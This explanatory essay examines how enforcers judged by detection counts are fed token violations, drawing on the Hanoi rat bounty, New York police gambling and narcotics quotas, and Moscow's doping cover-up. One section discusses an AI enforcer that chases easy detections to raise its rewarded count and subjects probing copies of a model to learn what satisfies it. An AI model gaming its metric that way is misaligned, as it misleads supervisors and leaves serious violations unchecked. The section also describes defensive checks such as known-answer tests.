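# When the people being monitored supply an AI enforcer with the violations it counts

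## How enforcers are judged by what they find

An enforcer is a person, agency or AI system that looks for violations of a rule and reports or punishes them. Examples include police forces, tax offices, environmental regulators and the software that removes posts from social networks. The people and organisations an enforcer watches are its subjects. Those who fund or supervise an enforcer rarely see the violations themselves, so they often judge its work by the number it finds, called the detection count. If a supervisor wants a certain number of violations, subjects can supply some at little loss to themselves, and the enforcer may then have no reason to look for the ones that matter. The enforcer's frontline staff, who do the checking and report the results to their superiors, can also supply such violations to reach that number.

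### The rat bounty in Hanoi

A colonial health campaign shows how a population can supply what officials count, although these officials counted dead rats and not crimes. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread bubonic plague arriving from southern China. Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered a bounty instead. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini's 2020 interview with the historian Michael Vann, describes the episode, which Vann pieced together from colonial archives. The daily forms he found begin in April with a few hundred dead rats. Daily totals between 7,000 and 14,000 soon became common, and the highest was over 20,000.

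Hanoi officials did not want thousands of rat carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. A tail was evidence that someone had handled a rat, but not that the rat was dead or had ever lived in a Hanoi sewer. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city, then found that villagers on the outskirts were farming rats for the bounty. They also discovered a trade that brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

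Economists and business journalists have made the story famous, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Vann warns that the daily count "was really a best guess", and nobody can tell from the forms which tails came from farms. The historian Matthew Schauer, in a *Book Review* of Vann's graphic history, accepts that local people exploited the bounty but does not discuss tails or farms. *Of rats and children*, a history of research on plague and malaria, cites Vann only for the destruction of rats in Hanoi. Neither adds independent evidence of the farms, so that part of the story rests on one historian's archival work. His work is decent support for the claim that people gamed the bounty, but it does not support any figure for how much of the count they faked.

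When plague reached Paris in 1920, the authorities paid 0.25 francs for each rat that people killed and delivered, according to *Of rats and children*. Because they required the whole animal, people could not be paid for cutting off a tail and letting the rat go, but the requirement would not have stopped anyone from breeding rats.

### What a detection count measures

Supervisors usually want to know about prevalence, which is how common violations are among all subjects, whether anyone has found them or not. The detection count is connected to prevalence through the miss rate, the share of existing violations that a search fails to find:

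detections = existing violations × (1 − miss rate)

An enforcer that reports 100 violations may have faced 125 and missed 20% of them, or faced 1,000 and missed 90%. Without the miss rate, the count gives only a lower limit on the number of violations, and if some were staged, the number of genuine violations may be lower than the count. The count goes up when subjects break the rules more often, when the enforcer works harder or better, and when subjects let it find more.

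In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, the economists Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) formally model delegated monitoring, in which one party watches on behalf of another. They consider a division head who reports few breaches of a company's code of conduct to headquarters. The division may be honest, or its head may hardly be looking. In another version of the paper, they note that different intensities of monitoring can produce identical detections even when the underlying misbehaviour differs greatly.

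The number of violations an inspector reports can depend on the inspector's effort and the restaurant's own choices, as well as on the state of the kitchen. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee used Florida data from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. They ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect. Their preferred explanation is that inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit and that restaurants focus their compliance on whatever a particular inspector cares about.

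The social media company Meta publishes its counts with a warning of this kind in *Content actioned*, which explains how it counts the posts it acts on. In a hypothetical attack, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link, and Meta identifies the link and removes them all. The count jumps by 10 million, mainly because the spammers chose a crude attack that was easy to detect. It may then drop sharply even if detection is improving.

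Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and took down 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both numbers cover only advertisements that Meta found, so they don't show how many stayed up. For several other kinds of content, Meta also estimates prevalence by labelling samples, using a measure that takes account of how often users see violations. On Facebook, the estimate for violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. However, these estimates depend on how the samples are labelled. The estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the same period, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

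All this matters more because people act on the count. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In an essay from the 1970s on evaluating social programmes, Campbell (2011) adds that using a measure this way also distorts the activity being measured. He gives the Chicago census as an example of a measure that avoided these problems. People trusted it despite its few safeguards against fraud, but were suspicious of the city's elections, which had elaborate ones. He thinks this is because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had decided very little until recently. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

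### Token violations

A token violation is a real or staged violation that its supplier lets the enforcer find, because being caught for it does the supplier little harm and finding it satisfies the enforcer. For example, a factory that illegally discharges waste at night might leave an expired fire extinguisher by the front door. The inspector writes up the extinguisher, has a violation to report, and leaves without looking further.

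Hiding a violation is a different tactic, but the two work well together. Heyes (1994, *Endogenous Inspectability*) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. If a firm only hides things, an inspector who has to report something may keep looking, and the extinguisher gives that inspector a reason to stop.

A staged violation is harder to expose than a made-up record of one that never happened. The staged violation does take place, if only for show, so an honest inspector can record it accurately, and someone who checks the paperwork against the site will find that they agree.

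Flooding an enforcer means sending it more violations or reports than it has time to handle, whereas token violations work on an enforcer that has time left but sees no reason to use it. The spammers in Meta's example also have a different motive. They greatly inflate the count, but they want people to click on a link, and they gain nothing from Meta being satisfied with its numbers.

The definition is hard to apply because an expired extinguisher looks the same whether the manager left it there on purpose or forgot about it. A high share of trivial findings is therefore only weak evidence of token violations. A convincing case also needs some evidence that the people being monitored chose what the enforcer would find.

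### Who arranges the finding

Sometimes the subject acts alone, having worked out what will satisfy an honest and perhaps diligent inspector. Stricter discipline for inspectors does little in this case because they have done nothing wrong. The enforcer has to search somewhere the subject did not prepare, which is one argument for auditing subjects at random.

Frontline staff can also act alone, without the subjects' knowledge. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Police departments under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes left complaints unrecorded, or postponed recording them until the crime was solved. Campbell notes that this was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed. If the original site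 or document still exists, a second, independent inspection of it (a back-check) can catch staff who choose or record badly.

Enforcers and the people they monitor can also collude. Campbell takes his example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied police work in the 1960s. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better the bargain. The confessions raised the police's rate of solved crimes, but Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he admitted to. New York gamblers had a similar arrangement with the police, supplying them with staged arrests. Usually an outsider has to uncover the collusion, because the subject's account and the officer's account support each other and both would lose by telling the truth. Campbell reports that in a Texarkana school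 programme that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test.

### An inspector with 100 hours

A short calculation with invented figures shows how tempting token violations can be, even for an inspector who takes no bribes and falsifies nothing.

| | Token violation | Serious violation |
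|---|---|---|
| Hours for one search | 2 | 50 |
| Chance that the search succeeds | 100% | 40% |
| Expected detections per hour | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Expected detections in 100 hours | 50 | 0.8 |

Suppose the supervisor sets a target of 20 detections. The inspector reaches it after 40 hours of token cases and stops. The remaining 60 hours are enough for one search for a serious violation, but the inspector has no reason to do it once the target is met. If the subjects had 20 token violations and 5 serious ones, the inspector has found 20 out of 25. The overall miss rate is only 20%, but the rate for serious violations is 100%, so the miss rate needs to be measured separately for each level of severity.

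Replacing the target with a reward for each detection makes things worse, because the inspector then spends all 100 hours on token cases for as long as subjects keep supplying them.

The obvious remedy is a severity weight, which sets how many minor violations one serious violation counts for in the enforcer's score. Searching for serious violations gives the higher average score only if the weight multiplied by 0.008 exceeds 0.5, which requires a weight above 62.5. With a weight of ten, the enforcer's best plan is still to search for minor violations.

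Even a weight above the threshold may not persuade an inspector to look for serious violations. At a weight of 70, two searches for serious violations earn an expected 56 points, compared with 50 points for a hundred hours of token cases. But both searches find nothing 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and an inspector whose job depends on this year's score may well prefer the certain 50.

Subjects can also raise the threshold. If they make token violations findable in one hour instead of two, the threshold doubles to 125. If they also hide serious violations well enough to halve the chance of success, it doubles again to 250. A supervisor who fixes the weight in advance therefore has to guess how much subjects will raise the threshold.

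Weighting cases by seriousness also puts pressure on whoever decides which cases are serious. Campbell reports that crime figures improved during President Nixon's crackdown on crime partly because crimes were moved into less serious categories. An enforcer that earns 70 points for a serious case has a reason to classify cases as more serious than they are.

### When the enforcer is a learning system

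The same arithmetic applies to a learning system, which is software that adjusts its behaviour according to which past actions were rewarded. If the reward is the detection count, the system will repeat whatever raised the count. With the figures above, it would need an average of 125 hours to find each serious violation, and could collect about 62 token ones in the same time. A system that shifts its effort towards whatever has been rewarded so far may give up on serious violations before finding one. A human inspector might begin to wonder why the easy cases keep turning up, but software will look into this only if its design or training gives it some reason to.

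The problem gets worse when an agency uses the same model at many sites. Florida's restaurants adapted to particular inspectors, and a new inspector upset the arrangement. Copies of one model installed at a thousand sites all behave alike, so a token violation that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Subjects may also be able to test the system. A firm that sees a human inspector once a year learns slowly what satisfies her, but if it can submit hundreds of slightly different documents to a program and see which ones are flagged, it can learn the same thing in an afternoon.

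The supervisor can also measure an AI enforcer's miss rate directly with known-answer tests, which are hidden test cases whose violations the tester knows in advance. Running a thousand of these tests on software costs far less than staging a thousand violations for human inspectors. The accuracy of the measurement depends on how closely the test cases resemble what subjects really conceal.

Supervisors may also hand the measurement to AI. In March 2026 Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules and was also using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If similar models do both jobs, they may overlook the same violations, and the prevalence estimate would then look reassuring because it omitted what the enforcer missed. Supervisors could check for this by having human reviewers independently label part of the sample.

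## New York gamblers who supplied the police with arrests

Around 1970, many of the New York police officers who were supposed to stop illegal gambling took regular payments from the people who ran it. They still had to make gambling arrests, and "accommodation arrests" let them do so without disturbing the business. An operator who was paying for protection agreed beforehand to provide someone for a token arrest, usually on evidence too weak to lead to more than a dismissal or a small fine.

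### What the operators paid for

Much of the evidence about the payments comes from the Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption in the city's police. Its first public witness was William Phillips, a patrolman who had taken bribes during his 14 years on the force. In testimony preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Knapp Commission Hearings; 4th Day* (1971), he described two kinds of payment. A "score" was a single bribe, often for not arresting someone. Under a "pad", gamblers and other businesses paid every month, and the officers of a unit shared the money. An officer's share was $400 to $1,500 a month.

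Operators on the pad hardly needed to hide, and the police could easily have found them to make arrests. Phillips named more than a dozen who worked in the 25th precinct, in East Harlem, and gave their street corners. They had operated for at least five years, and he thought about 95% of them were in the police department's file of known gamblers. One man took bets all day on two public telephones at 117th Street and Pleasant Avenue.

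Gamblers also had to pay the officers' superiors for protection. When some racketeers asked Phillips to arrange protection for a dice game, his contact quoted $1,500 for the police division, the same for the borough command above it, and another $500 or $600 for the local detective squad. The game never opened, and Phillips had only his contact's word for the borough's price. But according to The Village Voice's *The Knapp Connection*, the Knapp Commission concluded that police protected organised gambling at "precinct, division, and borough levels".

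### Why officers on the pad needed arrests

A police lieutenant with 28 years' service told the New York State Commission of Investigation (1972) that the department answered public complaints about gambling by saying it had made more gambling arrests than the year before, or twice as many as three years earlier.

A police unit that took money from gamblers and arrested nobody would have looked corrupt. In *Gambling Law Enforcement in Major American Cities*, Fowler, Mangione and Pratter (1978) studied 16 cities, including New York, and found that people were very likely to take a lack of gambling enforcement as a sign of police corruption.

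An arrest also did little harm to the gambler. Prosecutors in the cities that Fowler and colleagues studied generally did not ask for penalties that would deter anyone from running a gambling business. An operator could tolerate having an employee arrested now and then, as long as the police left the rest of the business alone.

Phillips's testimony that day was mostly about money, and it is much better evidence for the payments than for staged arrests. He described one case in which detectives arrested three people over a large quantity of untaxed cigarettes at a newspaper stand and also took a $10,000 bribe. He believed the three received suspended sentences. He had heard about the money from the two detectives on the case, and he did not say that anyone had arranged the arrests in advance.

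Later allegations from Hong Kong show more clearly how a subject might hand someone over. In *Seven hawkers arrested for 'staged arrest scheme'* (2000), the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) alleged that a syndicate had drawn up a roster of licensed street traders, who turned up in turn to be arrested. It believed the scheme had run for two years with the approval of some of the officers responsible for controlling street trading. ICAC's *Response Statement* similarly alleged that people who were neither operators nor gamblers had offered themselves to officers raiding a gambling stall on a public housing estate. These allegations come from another city three decades later, so they illustrate the method but cannot prove that New Yorkers used it.

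In New York the sequence was probably much the same. An officer who needed an arrest told the operator, who sent an employee or paid someone to stand in. The officer could then weaken the case by seizing little evidence or describing it vaguely, and the court would probably dismiss the charge. If it didn't, the operator could treat a small fine as a business expense. The operator kept his senior people and stayed open, while the officer had an arrest on his record and still collected his monthly payment.

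### The numbers game in the narcotics division

The pressure for arrests is easiest to see in the police department's narcotics division, where investigators obtained both officers' testimony and court results. The division's field officers had to make four arrests a month for felonies, the more serious class of crime. Officers called this the "numbers game", though it was unrelated to the illegal lottery of the same name.

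Supervisors applied the quota strictly. One patrolman told the New York State Commission of Investigation that supervisors added up each officer's arrests every six months and made no allowance for holidays or other police duties. An officer who spent three months on a special assignment came back 12 arrests behind. Officers who missed the quota could expect to go back to uniformed patrol. An arrest counted in full even if a judge threw out the case or a prosecutor reduced the charge. In 1967 the division had also linked expense payments to arrests, at $10 for a felony and $5 for a misdemeanour, up to $100 a month.

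The resulting totals were impressive:

| Narcotics arrests by New York City police | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 9,626 | 15,431 | 26,799 |
| Misdemeanours | 17,666 | 33,051 | 46,049 |
| Total | 27,292 | 48,482 | 72,848 |

Staffing and the quota might explain much of the increase in felony arrests. The narcotics division grew from 273 officers at the start of June 1969 to 782 in April 1971, and about 70% of them worked in field units. If everyone in those units had made four felony arrests a month, that would have come to about 26,000 a year, close to the total for the whole department in 1970. The match is only rough, because the division was still growing in 1970 and other officers made narcotics arrests too. Drug use was also rising, but the department could have produced a steep rise in felony arrests just by hiring people and giving each the same target.

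Restricting the quota to felonies failed to make officers pursue serious offenders because New York law made any sale of heroin a felony, whatever the amount. The typical sale that led to an arrest was one small envelope containing one or two grains (roughly 65 to 130 milligrams) of powder that was only 4–12% heroin. An addict selling this to another addict counted as much toward the quota as a major distributor and was far easier to catch. One officer said that investigating a bigger dealer might take three months, during which he would still have to make his four or five arrests a month. Officers therefore faced the same choice as the inspector with 100 hours. Frank Serpico, one of the officers whose complaints had led to the Knapp Commission, testified that his colleagues grabbed whatever they could to get an arrest on the record.

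Many of the cases collapsed in court:

| Cases | Number | Thrown out |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour possession, 1968 | 11,264 | 61% |
| Misdemeanour possession, 1969 | 15,876 | 60% |
| Drug loitering, Manhattan, 1970 | 8,078 | 94% |
| Narcotics division felony cases, 1969–71 | 2,899 | 37% |
| Special Investigation Unit felony cases, 1969–70 | 212 | 63% |

The narcotics division chose the 2,899 cases as representative of its work, so the 37% may make its record look better than it was. Even the convictions were often for minor offences. In 1968, 66% of the defendants whom the city's higher court sentenced in felony narcotics cases were convicted of misdemeanours, nearly all after plea bargains.

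One raid shows that an officer could get credit for felony arrests even when the cases were later dismissed. Six officers and a sergeant seized 14 ounces of heroin and arrested three people on a charge that carried up to 25 years in prison. The raid gave the arresting officer three of the four felony arrests he needed that month. The next day he reduced the charges against two of them to drug loitering, the lowest kind of narcotics misdemeanour, and the court dismissed both cases. The third case went to family court because of the defendant's age. The officer admitted that he had wanted the credit and had not expected the felony charges to stick. Almost two months later, the sergeant still didn't know what had happened in court.

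Officers chose the addicts because they were easy to catch, and nothing in this testimony about the quota suggests that major dealers arranged the arrests. The dealers still benefited because, as one patrolman put it, two or three other addicts would be ready to replace anyone the police took off the street. A gambling operator who supplied a stand-in arranged a similar benefit deliberately, while the dealers got theirs without anyone having to plan it.

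### What the quota adds to bribery

Bribery alone is enough to explain why police left gamblers alone. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission's *Report on Police Corruption and the Quality of Law Enforcement in Philadelphia* (1974) describes systematic corruption at all levels of that city's police. Investigators held 245 hearings with 351 witnesses and found more than 150 officers who could have faced criminal charges. Officers took payments from gambling and illegal drinking clubs, but also from restaurants and supermarkets. Some businesses paid for extra police services, which officers could accept money for without having an arrest target. The investigators listed an "unrealistic vice enforcement policy" among the conditions that encouraged corruption, but their general finding about payments is little help in judging whether anyone staged arrests.

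A bribe from a gambler gave an officer a reason to make no arrests, but he still needed some if he had a quota or his department wanted rising totals. A staged arrest of someone connected to the gambler let him satisfy both the gambler and his superiors.

The Hong Kong gambling case offers some support for treating the two motives separately. The investigation began with complaints that police were protecting the stall. In *12 police officers and six others charged for alleged perversion over arrests* (2002), ICAC announced charges against 12 officers over the arrests and against six people who had allegedly stood in for the real gamblers. It also said it had found no evidence of corruption. If the allegations were true, the officers may have wanted the arrests for their own sake, though they may also have taken bribes that investigators couldn't prove.

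A long list of minor gambling arrests could also result from police arresting operators who refused to pay, or punishing those who had stopped. Phillips described a more direct version of this in Manhattan. A man who owed $9,000 from a card game asked detectives to raid it, and they let the organiser carry on in return for $600 and a promise of monthly payments. Arrests meant mostly to make gamblers pay would fall on people outside the pad, while accommodation arrests would fall on employees or stand-ins of the operators inside it. Arrest totals can't separate the two, so someone would have to compare the names of those arrested with the list of who was paying.

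The quota is also much better documented for narcotics than for gambling. The narcotics division required four felony arrests a month, while the lieutenant's remarks about gambling concern the department's totals. Gambling officers may have faced a formal target or only a general expectation to show some activity. Either would have created a demand for staged arrests, but abolishing a written quota would remove only the formal target.

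The study of 16 cities helps show why police needed to look active, but it can't establish which arrests were genuine and wasn't designed to. Regional criminal organisations reportedly controlled much of the illegal gambling in about half of the cities, and those cities were much more likely to have had a public gambling-corruption scandal. However, Fowler and colleagues did not set out to investigate corruption, and they agreed to drop or change the survey questions that police officials thought most likely to embarrass their departments.

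### How the arrangement came to light

In 1967, Serpico and Sergeant David Durk told an assistant to the mayor about corruption among plainclothes officers, who handled gambling cases, according to The Village Voice's *What Frank Serpico Started*. The city's investigations commissioner heard about it the same year. Both officials acknowledged that the charges were extremely serious, but the Knapp Commission began only in 1970, after the two officers had taken their story to *The New York Times*, according to EBSCO's *Knapp Commission*.

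The commission's breakthrough came when one of its undercover agents caught Phillips taking bribes and he agreed to work for the investigators. He wore a hidden transmitter to find out how far up the department the payments went, posing as an officer whose friend wanted protection for a dice game. The recordings mattered because Phillips was an easy witness to attack, and the police commissioner, Patrick Murphy, called him a "rogue cop" during the hearings.

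The department could have had an earlier warning from court results. The narcotics figures came largely from court records and from the police themselves, so the department could have followed up its own arrests without undercover work. It could also have compared officers' reports of the drugs they seized with the amounts its laboratory received. When the New York State Commission of Investigation asked for those figures for large seizures by one unit in 1970, it found that about 68 pounds of heroin and cocaine were unaccounted for in eight cases, which nobody in the department had noticed.

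A high dismissal rate may come from staged arrests, sloppy police work or a charge that is hard to prove. Drug loitering cases failed almost everywhere in the city, which suggests that the charge itself was part of the problem. The rate is more informative when one officer or unit has a much larger share of cases dismissed than others bringing the same charge, and when the people arrested repeatedly turn out to work for the same few operators.

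### Attempts to fix it

The day after Phillips described the plainclothes force as thoroughly corrupt, listeners to the hearings learned that the department had moved 113 plainclothes officers, about a quarter of its gambling unit, back into uniform. Murphy said the transfers were routine and he had planned them for some time. Another 154 officers had just finished a five-week course and were starting plainclothes work. New officers might break up existing pads, but they would face the same demand for arrests. In 1964, the department had transferred many plainclothes officers from gambling and vice to narcotics, and they took their corrupt habits with them.

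Prosecutors also tried to stop the worst of the narcotics arrests. In mid-1970 Frank Hogan, the district attorney for Manhattan, met police officials to complain about the many hopeless loitering cases, and they promised to review their policy. The number of these cases reaching court in Manhattan fell 27%, from 4,666 in the first half of the year to 3,412 in the second. But the decline had already begun in May, and the share of cases thrown out rose from 93% to 96%. The meeting may have reduced the number of cases a little, but there is no sign that it improved the quality of the arrests.

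It is unclear how far the department changed its quotas after the hearings, or whether any change worked. The closest thing to a test is the Special Investigation Unit, an elite narcotics unit whose job was to spend time on major dealers. Officers saw a transfer there as an escape from arrest quotas. Yet 63% of the unit's completed cases ended in dismissal, and it was also the unit with the missing drugs. The test is imperfect because the unit had doubled in size in June 1969, and a former commander believed its officers then came under pressure to make small arrests to justify their numbers. Still, giving officers time for serious cases did little good when nobody checked how they used it.

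The New York State Commission of Investigation thought the department should judge arrests by the importance of the defendant and by whether they led to convictions. Officers would then have received no credit for cases they expected to lose. This would not have stopped accommodation arrests altogether, because an operator could pay his stand-in to plead guilty to a minor charge.

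## The Moscow laboratory that chose which doping positives to report

From late 2011 until August 2015, Russia's main anti-doping laboratory asked the country's Ministry of Sport what to do when an athlete's urine seemed to contain a banned drug. The ministry chose which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as clean. The ministry already had real violations and only had to decide which ones outsiders would see, whereas New York's gambling operators had to find someone for the police to arrest.

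The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for drug testing in international sport and accredits the laboratories that do it. The Moscow laboratory needed WADA's accreditation, but the ministry funded it and also wanted Russian athletes to win medals. The athletes were the people being monitored, and the laboratory's scientists were the frontline staff who reported results to WADA.

The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled Russia in November 2015 and described a cover-up to *The New York Times* the following May. WADA then gave Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, 57 days to investigate. In *The Independent Person Report*, McLaren (2016) called the laboratory's procedure the "Disappearing Positive Methodology" and concluded beyond reasonable doubt that it had existed.

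### From the first screen to a false negative

An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. A laboratory normally screens the A sample, runs a second analysis if the screen looks suspicious, and opens the B bottle if the athlete asks for a further check. In Moscow, a suspicious first screen led to these steps instead:

1. Laboratory staff stopped work on the sample. They noted the bottle number, the date, and the athlete's sex, sport and event, but did not know the athlete's name.
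2. They sent these details to a go-between. From 2013 this was usually Alexey Velikodniy, who worked for a ministry body that prepared the national teams.
3. The go-between gave the bottle number to Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, which looked up the name on the form from the athlete's test.
4. The deputy minister of sport, Yuri Nagornykh, received the full details, asked sports officials and coaches about the athlete, and gave one of two orders: SAVE or QUARANTINE.
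5. After a SAVE, the laboratory did no more analysis. It entered a negative result in WADA's database, ADAMS, and altered its own records to match. After a QUARANTINE, it finished the analysis in the normal way.

A quarantined athlete could still escape punishment if the full analysis was inconclusive or the athlete had medical permission to use the drug.

*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) prints an email exchange from October 2013 that shows how the sorting worked. Rodchenkov forwarded a list of positive samples to Velikodniy, calling it an emergency. Velikodniy replied that day about 15 samples and saved 11 of them, including those of a gold medallist in wrestling and four track cyclists who had taken EPO, a drug that improves endurance. The four he quarantined came from a French kickboxer, a Croatian, an Azerbaijani and a competitor in Russia's judo cup for the blind.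 Some of the athletes he saved were not stars. One of the cyclists had finished 13th in a Russian junior championship, and Velikodniy didn't know the name of a Paralympic skier on the list.

### What the numbers cover

McLaren's team catalogued 643 positive first screens and found the ministry's orders for 577 of them. More than half of the Russian athletes got a SAVE, while 88% of the foreign athletes got a QUARANTINE. By December 2016 the team had examined more files, and the totals had grown:

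| | July 2016 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive first screens | 643 | more than 1,000 |
| Orders from the ministry | 577 | more than 800 |
| Positives entered in ADAMS as negative | 312 | more than 500 |

The July report also states that the laboratory entered 89% of positive results as negative, but it doesn't make clear which results it counted. The 312 false negatives are only 49% of the 643 screens and 54% of the 577 orders, so the figure can't refer to either group. If the 312 are 89% of a smaller group, that group had about 350 cases. These may be the cases that investigators could trace through the emails and look up in ADAMS, but that is a guess. The figure therefore doesn't show that Moscow hid 89% of the positives it found.

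The December report's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Elsewhere it counts more than 1,231 samples for which the laboratory told the ministry about a Russian athlete's positive screen and then reported either a negative or nothing. This number may be so much higher than 500 because it includes the samples the laboratory never reported.

The ministry probably saved a larger share of Russians than the catalogue suggests. McLaren found that it usually saved elite Olympic athletes automatically, and that when staff needed to discuss those athletes' samples, they did so in person. A catalogue built largely from written messages would miss many of these cases.

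### Who was left to be caught

Witnesses told McLaren that the ministry tended to save medal winners and promising athletes, and let the laboratory process foreigners and unpromising Russians normally. At the 2013 Universiade, an international student competition held in Kazan, Russia, Velikodniy's final list of positives contained 32 athletes. All 17 Russians on it got a SAVE, and eight of them won medals. During the athletics world championships in Moscow a month later, a message about the samples read "All foreigners – quarantine!" The ministry made exceptions, saving at least one foreign footballer who played in the Russian league.

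Athletes had earlier bought protection, much as gamblers in New York did, by paying to hide their own positive results. Witnesses told an International Olympic Committee (IOC) commission chaired by Samuel Schmid, a former Swiss president, that this changed around 2011 or 2012. Schmid, Mitchell and colleagues (2017) report in *IOC Disciplinary Commission’s Report to the IOC Executive Board* that the scheme at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi seems to have covered the cost itself. The risk of being reported shifted from athletes who couldn't pay to those who were unlikely to win.

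A token violation may harm the person who is caught far more than its supplier. Unlike a gambler's stand-in, a quarantined athlete had agreed to nothing and could be banned from competing, while the ministry lost only an athlete it had little use for. When someone else chooses which violations to hand over, the least protected people are the obvious choice. Their cases also look sound, because their samples do contain the drug. The unfairness shows only when someone compares them with the athletes whose positives went unreported.

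The ministry also considered creating a false positive, according to Rodchenkov (2017) in *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov*, a sworn statement for the Schmid commission. He says that Nagornykh asked him in April 2013 to add a drug to the clean sample of a Ukrainian biathlete, whose team threatened Russia's chances at Sochi. Rodchenkov says he talked Nagornykh out of it by warning that another laboratory could tell that the drug had never passed through her body. He admits that laboratories could not tell this for every drug.

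### Did the reported positives protect the laboratory?

Officials used the reported positives to defend themselves. Vitaly Mutko, the sports minister at the time, told the Schmid commission that Russia had tested 12,000 to 20,000 samples a year between 2011 and 2015 and found 160 to 200 violations a year. He wrote that RUSADA had found more violations among its own athletes in 2014 than any other national agency, and that this confirmed Russia's programme was effective. Rodchenkov drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. Russia topped WADA's lists of violations in 2013, 2014 and 2015, with 549 in total, and he thought the numbers would have been much higher without the cover-up. Both men argued from counts of detected violations, without an estimate of the share that was missed.

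It is less clear whether officials let some athletes be caught in order to look honest, or simply did not care what happened to them. McLaren's percentages fit either explanation. The most direct evidence for the first is in the laboratory's emails, which the Associated Press described in CBS News' *Emails Show How Russian Officials Covered Up Mass Doping*. According to the article, officials routinely allowed obscure athletes to be banned so that the testing system would look efficient. In one email, Rodchenkov remarked that the laboratory had put nothing in ADAMS "for ages", apparently worried that such clean results would look suspicious. He sounds as if he wanted a few positives to show, but the article does not quote an order to provide them.

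Rodchenkov's concern for the laboratory's reputation is much better documented. Schmid and colleagues cite several emails in which he warned that saving athletes with very high levels of a drug could damage the laboratory's credibility abroad. In March 2014, when Rodchenkov was running the Olympic laboratory in Sochi alongside foreign experts, Velikodniy asked him to cover for nine track and field athletes. Rodchenkov agreed to save six, but he called the other three, whose samples were too obviously positive, "corpses who can't be brought back to life" and refused to save them.

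Protecting even a star athlete could become too risky. Lashmanova, a leading race walker, tested positive in January 2014, and the laboratory reported the result for her A sample. Her coach and others pressed Rodchenkov to report the B sample as clean. He drew up a table of arguments for and against, and warned Mutko that a false result could lead to new tests on samples from the 2007 and 2009 world championships, which could produce up to 20 more positives. Rodchenkov says that Mutko eventually told him to report whatever he found, and that he himself turned down a €300,000 bribe to do otherwise. The B sample was also positive.

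Lashmanova was a valuable athlete to give up, so her result was not a token violation in the usual sense. Her case and the emails show that fear of exposure limited whom the laboratory could save, but they don't show that anyone selected obscure athletes to raise the number of positives. Showing that would take evidence of a target, or of officials withholding protection because the laboratory had recently reported too few positives. The most likely explanation, though it is an inference, is that most of the reported positives came from people nobody had bothered to protect, and that officials then found those positives useful.

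### Samples that outlasted the false reports

A false entry in ADAMS did not change the athlete's urine sample, and the rules required the laboratory to keep negative samples for three months. Another laboratory could therefore expose the false entry by retesting the sample. Researchers have also used back-checks like this on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

WADA came close to uncovering the scheme this way in 2012. It had ordered tests on Russian athletes before the London Olympics, and in September it told Moscow to send 67 of the stored samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten athletes' samples were positive. He had clean urine for eight of them and put it in their A bottles, but nobody in Moscow yet knew how to open a B bottle without breaking the cap.

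One of the other two athletes, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, tested positive in Lausanne. In December 2012 she wrote to WADA, alleging that someone had swapped the A samples and asking it to test all the B samples. WADA did not test them. The Lausanne laboratory destroyed the samples in March 2013, although WADA had asked it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding. An earlier WADA inquiry, on which McLaren had also served, did not accept this explanation but lacked the evidence to pursue the matter. Russia's athletics federation banned Pishchalnikova for ten years.

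The near miss taught the Russians that they had to deal with the B bottles, and by February 2013 the Federal Security Service (FSB) had found a way to open and recap them. They needed this at Sochi, where foreign scientists worked in the laboratory during the day and a false entry would have been hard to hide. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall and replaced the urine with clean samples that the athletes had supplied months earlier. Rodchenkov says that the laboratory reported 38 positive findings from the Games and that nobody seemed to notice that none came from a Russian.

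In December 2014 a German television documentary about Russian doping prompted WADA to collect the samples stored in Moscow. WADA wrote ahead to ask the laboratory to keep them safe, which gave Rodchenkov time to destroy most of them. He first admitted to destroying 1,417 samples, but in his affidavit he gave the number as about 8,000. He also listed 37 positives that were too recent to throw away, and the FSB opened bottles overnight so that his staff could replace the urine.

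McLaren later had an expert examine 13 of the bottles that WADA took, including one that Rodchenkov said nobody had opened. The expert, who did not know which one that was, found marks from tampering on the other 12 but not on that one. DNA tests also found urine from the wrong person in some of the samples. These findings strongly support Rodchenkov's account of the swapping without depending on his honesty, which was in doubt because he had spent years falsifying results.

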